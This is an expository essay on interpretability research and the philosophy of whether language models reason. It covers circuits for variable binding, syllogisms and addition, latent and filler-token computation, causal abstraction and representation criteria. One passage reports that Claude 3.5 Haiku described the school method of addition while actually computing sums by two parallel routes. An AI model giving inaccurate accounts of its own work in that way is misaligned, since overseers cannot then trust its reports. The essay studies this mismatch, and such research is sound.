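Researchers have more control when they train a small network themselves on a single task. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short computer programs. One program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, followed by a question about the value of z. To answer, the network has to follow the chain from z to q to b to 8. Each program had 16 such lines before the question. The chains were up to four steps long, and many lines belonged to chains that were irrelevant to the question. The task is close to the one the chain program solves, with variables in place of people.

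The network learned in three stages:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | The answer is a number |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | The answer is often the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rising to over 99.9% | How to follow the chain |

The guess in the middle stage works surprisingly well because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. If the researchers had stopped at that stage, a tester who used mostly long chains might have thought the network could follow them.

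To see how the trained network worked, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain, for example from 8 to 3, and copied ("patched") the network's activity on the changed program into its run on the original. The network answered 3 only when they patched certain positions. The effective position was the 8 itself in the early layers, then the b in "q = b", then the q in "z = q", and finally the end of the program. The number moved along the chain one link at a time through successive layers. The same component handled both the second and third links, which suggests that it was applying one operation repeatedly.

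The researchers also found that separate parts of the activity represented numbers and variable names. Swapping only the number part had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time.

The network gave correct answers for 49,000 programs that were not in its training data, and the interventions show that it didn't rely only on a number's position. So a transformer can learn to track which value belongs to which variable without having that ability built in, which some critics of neural networks had doubted. The evidence is less complete for the longest chains, where the signal was weaker at the later links.

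The finished network still used its early guess, however. When the answer was on the first line, it sent that number straight to the end of the program without following the chain. The chain-following method overrode the guess only when the guess would have been wrong. Wu and colleagues' network therefore answered some programs by a shortcut and others by working through them, whereas training eventually removed the memorised answers from the network that Nanda and colleagues studied for grokking.

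Other small networks have learned similar methods. Pan and colleagues describe a transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through tree diagrams. It worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per layer. When a path was too long for this method, it used a rule of thumb based on looking one step ahead.

### A syllogism circuit and its interference

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) investigated whether GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 language model trained on ordinary text rather than only on chains, had learned a general procedure for following them. They gave it arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with randomly chosen letters, and compared how strongly it predicted C and B as the next word.

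The model is at first more likely to answer B, because some components in the early layers detect the phrase "All A are B" and promote its repetition. Other components detect that B has occurred twice. A component in the middle layers then suppresses B, and later components carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the answer.

Disabling this circuit damaged performance, and the circuit alone was enough to restore it. The same was true when the researchers used numbers in place of letters, or wrote "Each A is B", so recalling familiar arguments can't explain the result. But Kim and colleagues describe the procedure as a kind of error correction, in which the model starts towards a wrong answer and then blocks it, unlike anything in a logic textbook.

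They next replaced the letters with words. The circuit was still necessary. It was also largely sufficient when the premises were true, as in the argument that all men are mortal, but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond". Other parts of the model, which encode what it has learned about the world, also affected the answer.

A further test supports this. In an argument of this form, whether the first premise is about pilots or bakers makes no difference to the conclusion's last word. When the terms were letters, changing the first one shifted the model's preference for the right answer by only 0.35% on average. When they were words, the shift was about 300%, though it varied greatly between arguments. In at least one model, then, belief bias arises because stored knowledge interferes with a procedure that ignores content.

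Of the 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without extra assumptions, GPT-2 Medium completed only four correctly at least 60% of the time, and one only 4% of the time. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. The researchers tested only valid arguments. A method that blocks the repeated term and names the remaining one might complete some invalid arguments just as readily, so the results don't show that the model can distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones.

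Kim and colleagues found a compatible pattern in three other models, including the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and a variant of it in two Qwen models. The smallest models showed no stable pattern. In larger versions of GPT-2, more components contributed to the answer, and the researchers suspect this is because stored knowledge interfered more.

### Adding by two routes at once

Arithmetic has a standard written method, so it is a good way to test whether a model's explanation of its work matches what it computes. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates that the answer is near 92. A parallel route computes the last digit exactly, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network combines the two results to get 95.

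When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced how it computed the sum in this conversation and found the same two routes. They think the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a separate process. The model's own account would therefore have been misleading evidence about its method in this case.

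The trace is also evidence against the model having memorised every sum of two-digit numbers. It has memorised the sums of single digits, as people do, and uses them in many settings. For example, the features for adding a 6 and a 9 were active when the model predicted the publication year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number was 36, and the year before the first volume was 1959. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

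The model can also use the results as intermediate steps. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it represents the 9 and multiplies it by 3. Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, keep it from giving 9 as the answer. So the model can use a stored fact about single digits in a flexible calculation.

Other researchers have found even less unified methods. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) sorted individual neurons by the rule of thumb each one seemed to follow, such as favouring answers within a certain range or answers with a certain pattern of digits. None of these neurons does the sum alone, but many of them together can favour the right number.

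Some rules of thumb are unreliable. Pan and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues found models that ignored order in arithmetic problems, as if 7 − 3 and 3 − 7 were the same. The models did well when every problem followed a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises. Claude's two routes are also untidy, but they give the right answer for a good reason.

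### Answers that arrive before their premises

In the Dallas question, the model activates Texas before Austin. Many researchers have assumed that models answer longer questions the same way, with each fact appearing in a later layer than the one before. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* on two general language models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using questions that needed up to four facts. A three-fact question would be "What is the capital of the country where the author of *Don Quixote* was born?", which leads through Cervantes and Spain to Madrid. They analysed only questions that the model answered correctly and whose separate facts it also knew.

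To read the activity at a given word and layer, the researchers copied it into a separate prompt and looked at what the model then wrote. For two-fact questions, the intermediate answer became readable before the final answer, as expected. But for four-fact questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable first, at about layer 4 on average, at the last word of the question. The first intermediate answer became readable between layers 5 and 6 at the name the question started from, and at about layer 19 at the last word.

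Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers of these models call up many associated facts at once, including possible final answers, and that later layers select among them. They conclude that the models don't work through long questions one fact per layer. Someone who hears "Don Quixote" and "capital" may likewise think of Madrid before Cervantes. Interventions supported part of this proposal. Disrupting early-layer activity near the end of the question made the right answer less likely, especially in the weaker model and on longer questions.

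The result shows that these two models don't always work in a strict step-by-step order, but they may still use intermediate facts. An answer that can be read early may be only one of several candidates, and the model may need the later steps to choose it. The reading method could also miss an intermediate answer that the model represents in some other form.

Association is less useful for calculations with new numbers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answers without writing any steps. With the network's depth scaled to 100 layers, the Jacobian lens showed 21 as the top result from about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 near the end. Patching confirmed that the model was using these values at those depths. Perhaps models work through the steps in order only when they can't get the answer by association, but nobody has tested this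 by giving one model both kinds of problem.

### Two known facts that a network can't join

A model may know that A leads to B and that B leads to C, yet fail to infer that A leads to C. The transformers that Wang and colleagues trained had this problem. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in an eight-layer transformer they trained from scratch on facts about invented things.

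The training covered every fact individually. It also included two-fact questions, but these used only some of the facts, which we can call the practised facts. The finished network answered new two-fact questions perfectly if both facts were practised. It also learned to answer many questions in which only the second fact was practised. But if the second fact was unpractised, it did hardly better than chance, even though it answered correctly when asked for that fact alone.

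By layer 5, the network had computed the link between the two facts, B in our example, so the first step was not the problem. The researchers then replaced its representation of B with one taken from an unrelated fact that also leads to B. Late in training, the network still gave the right final answer after this swap, so it had learned to represent B the same way wherever B came from.

The trouble arose in the upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into a word. In a two-fact question, the lower layers find B, so the upper layers have to look up what B leads to. They had learned to do this only for practised facts. The unpractised fact was stored in the lower layers, which had already run by the time it was needed.

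Based on this diagnosis, the researchers built a network that runs the same layers twice, so that the second pass can start from B and look up the next fact in the layers that store it. This network could join all four combinations of practised and unpractised facts. In another experiment, they trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presented in the network's internal form. This also helped a great deal, although the extra training contained no two-fact questions. So the original failures can't have come from missing knowledge.

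Something similar happens in general language models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) mentions an experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied activity from a late layer back into an earlier one, giving the model another chance to look up the second fact. This corrected up to 66% of the previously wrong answers. Writing out the intermediate answer should help for the same reason, since the text goes back in at the first layer.

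An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so an operation it has learned at one depth may not be available at another. The chain program doesn't have this problem because it uses the same few lines of code for every link. The network that Wu and colleagues trained partly avoided it by reusing a component for two links.

### Hidden steps in place of written ones

Some developers try to give models extra steps without any text. After each step, the model's internal activity is fed back in as input, and only the final answer appears as words. One reason to do this is that internal activity can hold more information than text. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one token can carry about 15 bits and a typical internal state about 41,000. But nobody can read these steps, so researchers have to inspect the model's internal activity to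 find out whether it is really taking them.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) inspected a three-layer transformer with six such hidden steps. In training, it learned to match the internal state of a version that wrote out its working. The task was to multiply the first number in a list by the second, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50, then repeat with the result and the next number until the list ends. From 3, 4 and 5, for example, the model should get 13 (3 × 4 + 1) and then 16 (13 × 5 + 1 is 66, which leaves 16).

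With two or three rounds of multiplication, the intermediate results were readable in the hidden steps. The two-round version also shows that the model may not be using a result just because it is readable. The 13 in our example would be readable at all six hidden steps. When the researchers spoiled the second number in the list and then restored the original activity at the start of the hidden steps, the model recovered completely. Restoring it at the later steps did nothing, so the model was no longer using the information there.

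With four or more rounds, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable, so the model wasn't simply carrying out one round in each hidden step. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much of the list affects the answer. If the multiplier is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model no longer has to store which one it had. With a prime number in place of 50, different numbers always lead to different results (unless the multiplier is 0), so everything earlier continues to matter. In those versions, the model's accuracy fell, and the signs of intermediate results faded or disappeared.

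The model was tiny, and a larger one might manage a longer series of hidden steps. But the experiment shows that training a model to imitate step-by-step working, and giving it room for the steps, doesn't guarantee that it will take them.

### What happens during a row of dots

Large models can also answer more accurately when meaningless text comes before the answer. Brauer and colleagues studied two released models with hundreds of billions of parameters, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They asked questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and required the answer either immediately after the question or immediately after filler, such as a row of dots or "1 2 3 4 5". On questions like the one about Mozart, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to 72%. On small systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%.

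The filler helped only if it came between the question and the answer, where the model could work on the question while processing the dots. When a question required adding two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, researchers could use the logit lens to read the first number early in the dots and the second later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

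To check that the model was using this information, the researchers took the stored activity for the dots from one problem and put it into another. With the equations, this changed the answer about 35% of the time. The model gave the other problem's answer only 6% of the time, but on average that answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers. So the dots carried information about the particular problem, and the model used it. They weren't helping just by making the prompt longer or more familiar.

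Filler can't fully replace written working. With filler dots, the intermediate values of the equations appeared in the same order across the layers as when the model answered immediately, but they were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Dots give a network more places to compute in parallel, but they don't record results for later passes, which would explain why filler didn't help with He and colleagues' rotation task.

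These experiments show that a model's computation isn't limited to what its text expresses, but that computation can still be discovered. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values from the internal activity alone 82% to 94% of the time, using another language model to pick them out from a list of candidate words.

### Concepts a model can report and reason with

Much of a model's processing, such as keeping its grammar consistent, has nothing to do with working anything out. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Claude models keep a small set of representations for more flexible use. These are the patterns, found with the Jacobian lens, that dispose a model to say a particular word. About 25 are active at a time, mainly in the middle layers, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

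In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never named the language, then swapped the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected an inserted French sentence. The model evidently had the information in more than one form, and used one to answer questions about the language and another to write in it.

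The researchers compare this arrangement to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available to many processes in the brain at once. That theory is about conscious access, and the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache take up the question of consciousness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). We can learn from the experiments about how a model gets its answers whether or not it has a conscious workspace.

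If the patterns are available to many processes, swapping one should change the answers to many different questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in place of France's. They repeated such swaps with 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swaps produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swapping countries worked best, and swapping numbers worked poorly. So the same representation can feed several operations, as a general procedure would require, but the method often fails to show this. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the model may represent small numbers in some other way.

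Finally, the researchers suppressed the ten most active patterns at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model remained about as good at judging whether a review was positive, answering multiple-choice questions and finding a phrase in a text. This is strong evidence that the model does not answer two-hop questions in the same way as it does everything else. With the patterns suppressed, it did much better on school maths problems if it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to keep in its internal activity.

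## Why knowing the mechanism may leave the question open

Suppose researchers finished their study of the network that Wu, Geiger and Millière trained to follow chains of variables, and could say what every number in it contributes to the answer. They would know exactly how it gets from "z = q", "q = b" and "b = 8" to 8. To say whether it reasons, they would still need a criterion, and the five views give different verdicts on the same facts:

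| View | Does the network reason? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning needs a thinker who takes the premises as support | No | We don't hold it responsible for its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it takes "q = b" to support its answer |
| Reasoning is a rule-governed process | Yes by Shea's standard, when it follows the chain; doubtful by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's | It handles any names and numbers in the same way, but may have no general rule of logic |
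| Reasoning is a search whose length depends on the problem | Probably not | Each link depends on the one before, but the network always runs the same number of layers |
| Predicting text is not reasoning | No | It is a fixed function from text to probabilities |
| Performance is enough | Yes, for programs of this size | It answers nearly all new programs correctly |

The verdicts of the rule-governed and search views depend on what the researchers found inside. Højer could give his verdict before anyone looked, and someone who thinks performance is enough could rely on test results. Boghossian's criterion concerns something internal, but nobody knows what arrangement of numbers would amount to taking one thing to support another.

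People also disagree about machines whose workings are well understood. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined over 100 million positions a second and scored them using rules based on the knowledge of grandmasters. Lyre (2019) argues in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* that Deep Blue did not really play chess, because it only manipulated symbols according to rules. On the rule-governed view of reasoning, manipulating symbols in this way is evidence that the machine did reason.

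Lyre finds this kind of objection much weaker against AlphaGo, a Go program that improved by playing against itself. But a copy with AlphaGo's final weights typed in by hand would choose the same moves by the same steps. If learning matters in itself, even a perfect description of how a system works now leaves out the relevant history of how it came to work that way.

### The program in a cup of coffee

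So far we have assumed that there is a fact about which procedure a system carries out. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation.

When the chain program is asked "Bea or Eve?", it starts at Bea and moves to Cal, Dee and Eve. Now suppose a cup of coffee cools from 80 degrees to 79, 78 and 77. If we label these four temperatures "Bea", "Cal", "Dee" and "Eve", the coffee passes through the program's states in the right order. With other labels, it would pass through the states of a chess program. If such labeling were enough for something to count as running a program, we would learn nothing about a network from being told that it runs the chain program.

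Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that these arguments treat each state of a system as a single unit and put few restrictions on how the states are labelled. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the state of a program usually has several parts, such as the six statements and the person it has reached. A physical system running the program must have parts that correspond to these, and the parts must affect one another as the program requires.

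This also covers what would have happened if the input had been different. If the statement about Cal had said that Cal was taller than Fay, the chain program would have gone from Cal to Fay. No part of the coffee corresponds to that statement, so there is no part we could change to send the coffee to "Fay". Researchers test for this kind of dependence when they copy activity from one run of a network into another.

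Chalmers's reply deals with the coffee, but it leaves open how freely we may relate a network's activity to the parts of a program. Some freedom is necessary. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists had suggested doing this in two stages, first checking each pair and then comparing the results. Researchers could not find neurons that stood for "the first pair matches", but they found the two-stage procedure when they rotated the axes used to describe the activity of a group of neurons.

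Too much freedom in translating a system's internal states into the steps of a procedure makes the result meaningless. A circuit might go from the four objects to the final answer in one step, and also check whether the first pair matches without ever using that check. We could then define "the second pair matches" as true whenever the unused check agrees with the final answer. This definition always gives the right value, and with suitably complicated interventions the circuit even counts as carrying out the two-stage procedure, although we worked out the supposed intermediate step from the answer. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a system carries out a computation only relative to a set of permitted translations, and they ask whether a case like this should qualify.

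### How any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem is serious. They studied a common test in which researchers choose an algorithm and train a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's intermediate values. The researchers then use the map to copy a value from the network's run on one input into its run on another. If the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count the two as matching.

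If the map can be as complicated as we like, any network matches any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in a suitable order to line up with the algorithm's steps.
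- The network gives the right answers.

The researchers argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models, though some networks violate the second or third. The theorem holds because a complicated map can use complete information about the input and the network. In effect, the map can run the algorithm itself and then select activity that makes the network produce the required output.

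This happened in an experiment in which language models had to name the recipient of a gift. A text introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and said that Kristi gave something away, so the correct answer was Juana. The proposed algorithm checks which name is repeated and answers with the other. When the map between the algorithm and the model was flexible enough, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they were untrained and couldn't do the task.

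Two restrictions made the test more informative. The first was to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activity but not bend it. With these maps, the match became nearly perfect only in a fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task. The second was to test on new names. A map that captures the model's method should work for names that weren't used to fit it, but a flexible map fitted to one set of names failed on another.

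Nobody has shown that networks must store everything in a linear form. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were poor at detecting whether each square held a black or a white disc, while nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Other researchers then found that linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had stored the information linearly, but the first researchers had probed for the wrong categories.

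### A carried one that the model hardly uses

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a language model for the rule of using "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman", which no competent English speaker follows. They found a linear map that made the model appear to have this rule.

One direction in the model's activity differed between sentences about men and sentences about women. Changing the activity in another direction made a plural verb more likely. There was no reason for the two to be connected in the model, but the map combined them into a single supposed variable. As a result, copying "woman" from one sentence to another also made the model more likely to produce "are".

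The researchers found a more worrying case involving addition. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. An obvious hypothesis is that it carries the one, as children learn to do at school. If so, copying the internal value for "nothing to carry" from the model's processing of 18 + 11 into its processing of 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one that had the predicted effect.

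They then removed the part of the activity that the map had used. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model seems to barely need that part, although this isn't conclusive because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Someone who stopped after the successful swap would have reported that Llama adds by the school method.

The researchers also found a way to tell such cases apart. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, the differences in activity between sentences with singular and plural subjects lined up with the changes that altered the verb. In the spurious cases, the two directions were at right angles.

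A successful intervention is therefore weaker evidence when researchers had to train a map to make it work. Wu, Geiger and Millière did not train a map when they traced a number along its chain, so their result is less open to this objection.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

Even without flexible maps, researchers may find several explanations that pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to determine whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different combinations of simple logical steps can do this. For example, a system could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

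The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that did the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's activity was consistent with about 536 different series of logical steps. The researchers also took two particular algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

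Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one, and one extra neuron would be an odd reason to dismiss a completely different account.

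These networks are far simpler than language models, so we can't assume that language models have as many rival explanations. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales.

Rival explanations matter here only if they lead to different verdicts on whether a system reasons. Any correct account of the tiny network has to combine both inputs, because neither alone determines the answer. If combining them were our criterion for reasoning, we wouldn't need to choose among the 85 circuits. In the height task, it would matter a great deal whether a transformer works like the score learner or the chain program, but we could find out by reversing the order of heights. The tiny network has only four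 basic inputs, so it allows far fewer tests of this kind.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control a network. They also suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Ablating Llama's supposed carrying was a similar test, and it showed that the model could do without the part that was meant to explain its answers.

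### Conditions for beliefs and for reasoning

Philosophers have tried to connect findings inside networks with words like "represents" and "believes" by listing conditions that researchers can test. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four that together are enough for an internal state to represent something:

- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system is able to exploit that information.
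- Exploiting it enables the system to behave in a robust way towards the thing.
- The state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets. If I could use it only to mop up spilt milk, I wouldn't be exploiting that information, and the map wouldn't represent the streets for me. Yetman leaves open whether all four conditions are necessary and whether a language model's representations count as beliefs.

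Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four conditions for belief-like states in a model. The states should be largely accurate on matters the model can be expected to know about (accuracy), fit together logically (coherence), and work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should use them in producing its output (use). Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested probes that read from a model's activity whether a statement was true. Probes trained on ordinary statements often failed on statements containing "not". They had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in their training examples but not elsewhere.

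A probe can also compute the information it is supposed to detect. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine an Othello network whose activity records only the list of moves. If a probe learned the rules of the game during training, it could work out the position from that list, even though the network never did. To rule this out, researchers can edit the network's activity and check whether its moves fit the edited position.

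A similar list for reasoning might require that:

- the system represents each premise, by conditions like Yetman's
- changing its representation of a premise changes the conclusion in the way that the premise's content requires
- the same procedure works for premises about new things
- the system doesn't draw the conclusion when the premises fail to support it

The variable-tracking network does well on the first three criteria, at least when it follows the chain. GPT-2 Medium's syllogism circuit arguably meets the third, but we don't know whether the model meets the fourth.

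A list like this is useful because researchers can test each item separately and say which ones a system fails. But the list is a more precise version of the rule-governed view, so it wouldn't persuade Boghossian or Højer.

Explaining reasoning as a process that operates on representations may also be circular. One of the conditions on representation that Goldstein and Levinstein take from earlier theories is that a system's reasoning with its representations should follow familiar patterns. If a system must reason in order to represent anything, we can't use representation to explain reasoning. Yetman's conditions avoid this problem because they don't mention reasoning.

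We would also have to decide how demanding the criteria for reasoning should be. Grzankowski and colleagues describe the same problem for belief. People typically feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against what they believe. On a demanding account, this discomfort is part of belief, so a system without it has no beliefs, while on a very lenient account even a chess computer may have them. Human reasoning comes with feelings of confidence and a bias towards believable conclusions, and we can't learn whether a reasoner must have these too by looking inside a network.

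Our concepts may not settle whether a system reasons. In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how mental concepts apply to them. We could then ask how best to revise the concepts, though Goldstein and Levinstein don't pursue this. Such indeterminacy is plausible for "reasoning", because people developed the word for humans, in whom solving hard problems, giving reasons and being responsible for conclusions usually go together.

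### No rules among the neurons

At a fine enough level of detail, a brain is only cells exchanging chemicals and electrical signals, and it contains no more modus ponens than a computer's multiplications do. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that anyone who denies that models have mental states because they only multiply matrices must either accept a parallel argument about people or explain why that argument fails.

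We therefore need a reason to describe a system at one level of detail instead of another. Yetman borrows an example from Shea, in which a squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points and around many obstacles. A description in terms of nerve cells would differ for each route. If we say that the squirrel represents where the feeder is and wants to get there, one explanation covers every route.

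The description "it follows the statements from one person to the next" likewise explains the chain program's answers to all 152 million inputs in the height task, whereas a record of the computer's electrical activity would be different for each input. A description can also be too general. Yetman remarks that "what happens, happens" covers every case without explaining any of them. At a good level of detail, a short description predicts what the system will do in cases we haven't yet tried.

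By this standard, a less accurate description can be the better one. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares pairs of objects correctly except for one combination of inputs. We could say that it checks whether the objects match and occasionally gets it wrong, or that it perfectly follows a more complicated rule that includes the exception. The second description fits the network's behaviour better, but it implies that the network never makes a mistake.

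A man who usually reasons well about "if" but turns over the wrong card in the Wason task could also be following some odd rule of his own perfectly. We say he made a mistake because the usual rule for "if" is simpler and explains much more of what he does. So to say that a system reasons but made a mistake on some occasion, we have to choose between descriptions that fit the same internal facts. The choice isn't arbitrary, because simpler descriptions often predict new cases better, but we can't make it from a record of the system's activity alone.

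### Asking a finer question

Geiger and colleagues imagine that scientists could record and change anything in a brain, as they now can in an artificial network. Many researchers have argued that scientists with this access would still be far from understanding thought. The records would be of little use until someone found a higher-level description that explained them.

A good description of the mechanism can still answer many of the questions people have in mind when they ask whether a model reasons. It can show that the model isn't just looking up answers, and it can predict failures that ordinary tests would miss. Anyone who knew about the variable-tracking network's early guess could have predicted that, at that stage, it would fail on programs whose chains began further down. Finding out why their network couldn't join certain facts also allowed Zhang, Wang and colleagues to build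 one that could.

Beckmann and Queloz suggest giving up the general question of whether language models understand. They ask instead which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding:

| Tier | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature that unites many descriptions of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
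| State of the world | Connections between features that reflect facts, updated if the facts change | The current position in a game of Othello |
| Principled | A compact procedure that replaces many memorised facts | The rotation method for adding |

The bridge feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers set its activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature affected the model's output as well as responding to the topic.

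The Othello network belongs in the middle tier because each move can change the colour of many discs. Researchers trained it without any game that began with one of the opening moves, which excluded about a quarter of the possible games. The network still produced legal moves in those games, so it wasn't repeating sequences from its training.

A model can be in different tiers for different tasks, or use mechanisms from several tiers at once. Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture is one way models differ from people. The mixture also explains how one person can point to a memorised answer and another to a general procedure, and both be right about the same model.

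The tiers are a limited guide to reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish this from a general ability to reason. Either can exist without the other. You can infer that Oleg is skittish from premises about meerkats while knowing nothing else about meerkats, and a network might have a compact method for one kind of sum without ever linking one conclusion to another. Nwadike and colleagues classify learning of this kind as comprehension, even though it belongs in Beckmann and Queloz's top tier.

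David Chalmers (2025) has proposed a different aim, which he calls propositional interpretability. Researchers would describe a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. The ambitious version is a "thought log", a running record of all the system's relevant attitudes. For the height task, the log might show a model accepting that Bea is taller than Cal and Cal is taller than Dee, and then accepting that Bea is taller than Dee.

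A log of a model's beliefs would come closer than a list of features to what many philosophers mean by reasoning, because it would identify premises and a conclusion. But researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a belief in a language model, which again requires choosing conditions. Listing the beliefs in order also wouldn't show that the model drew the last from the others. A log of the thoughts of Boghossian's depressive would list that he is having fun and then that there is much suffering in the world, even though he doesn't infer the second from the first. To distinguish such a sequence from an inference, the log would have to record why each belief arose, and its designers would have to decide which causes make a step an inference.
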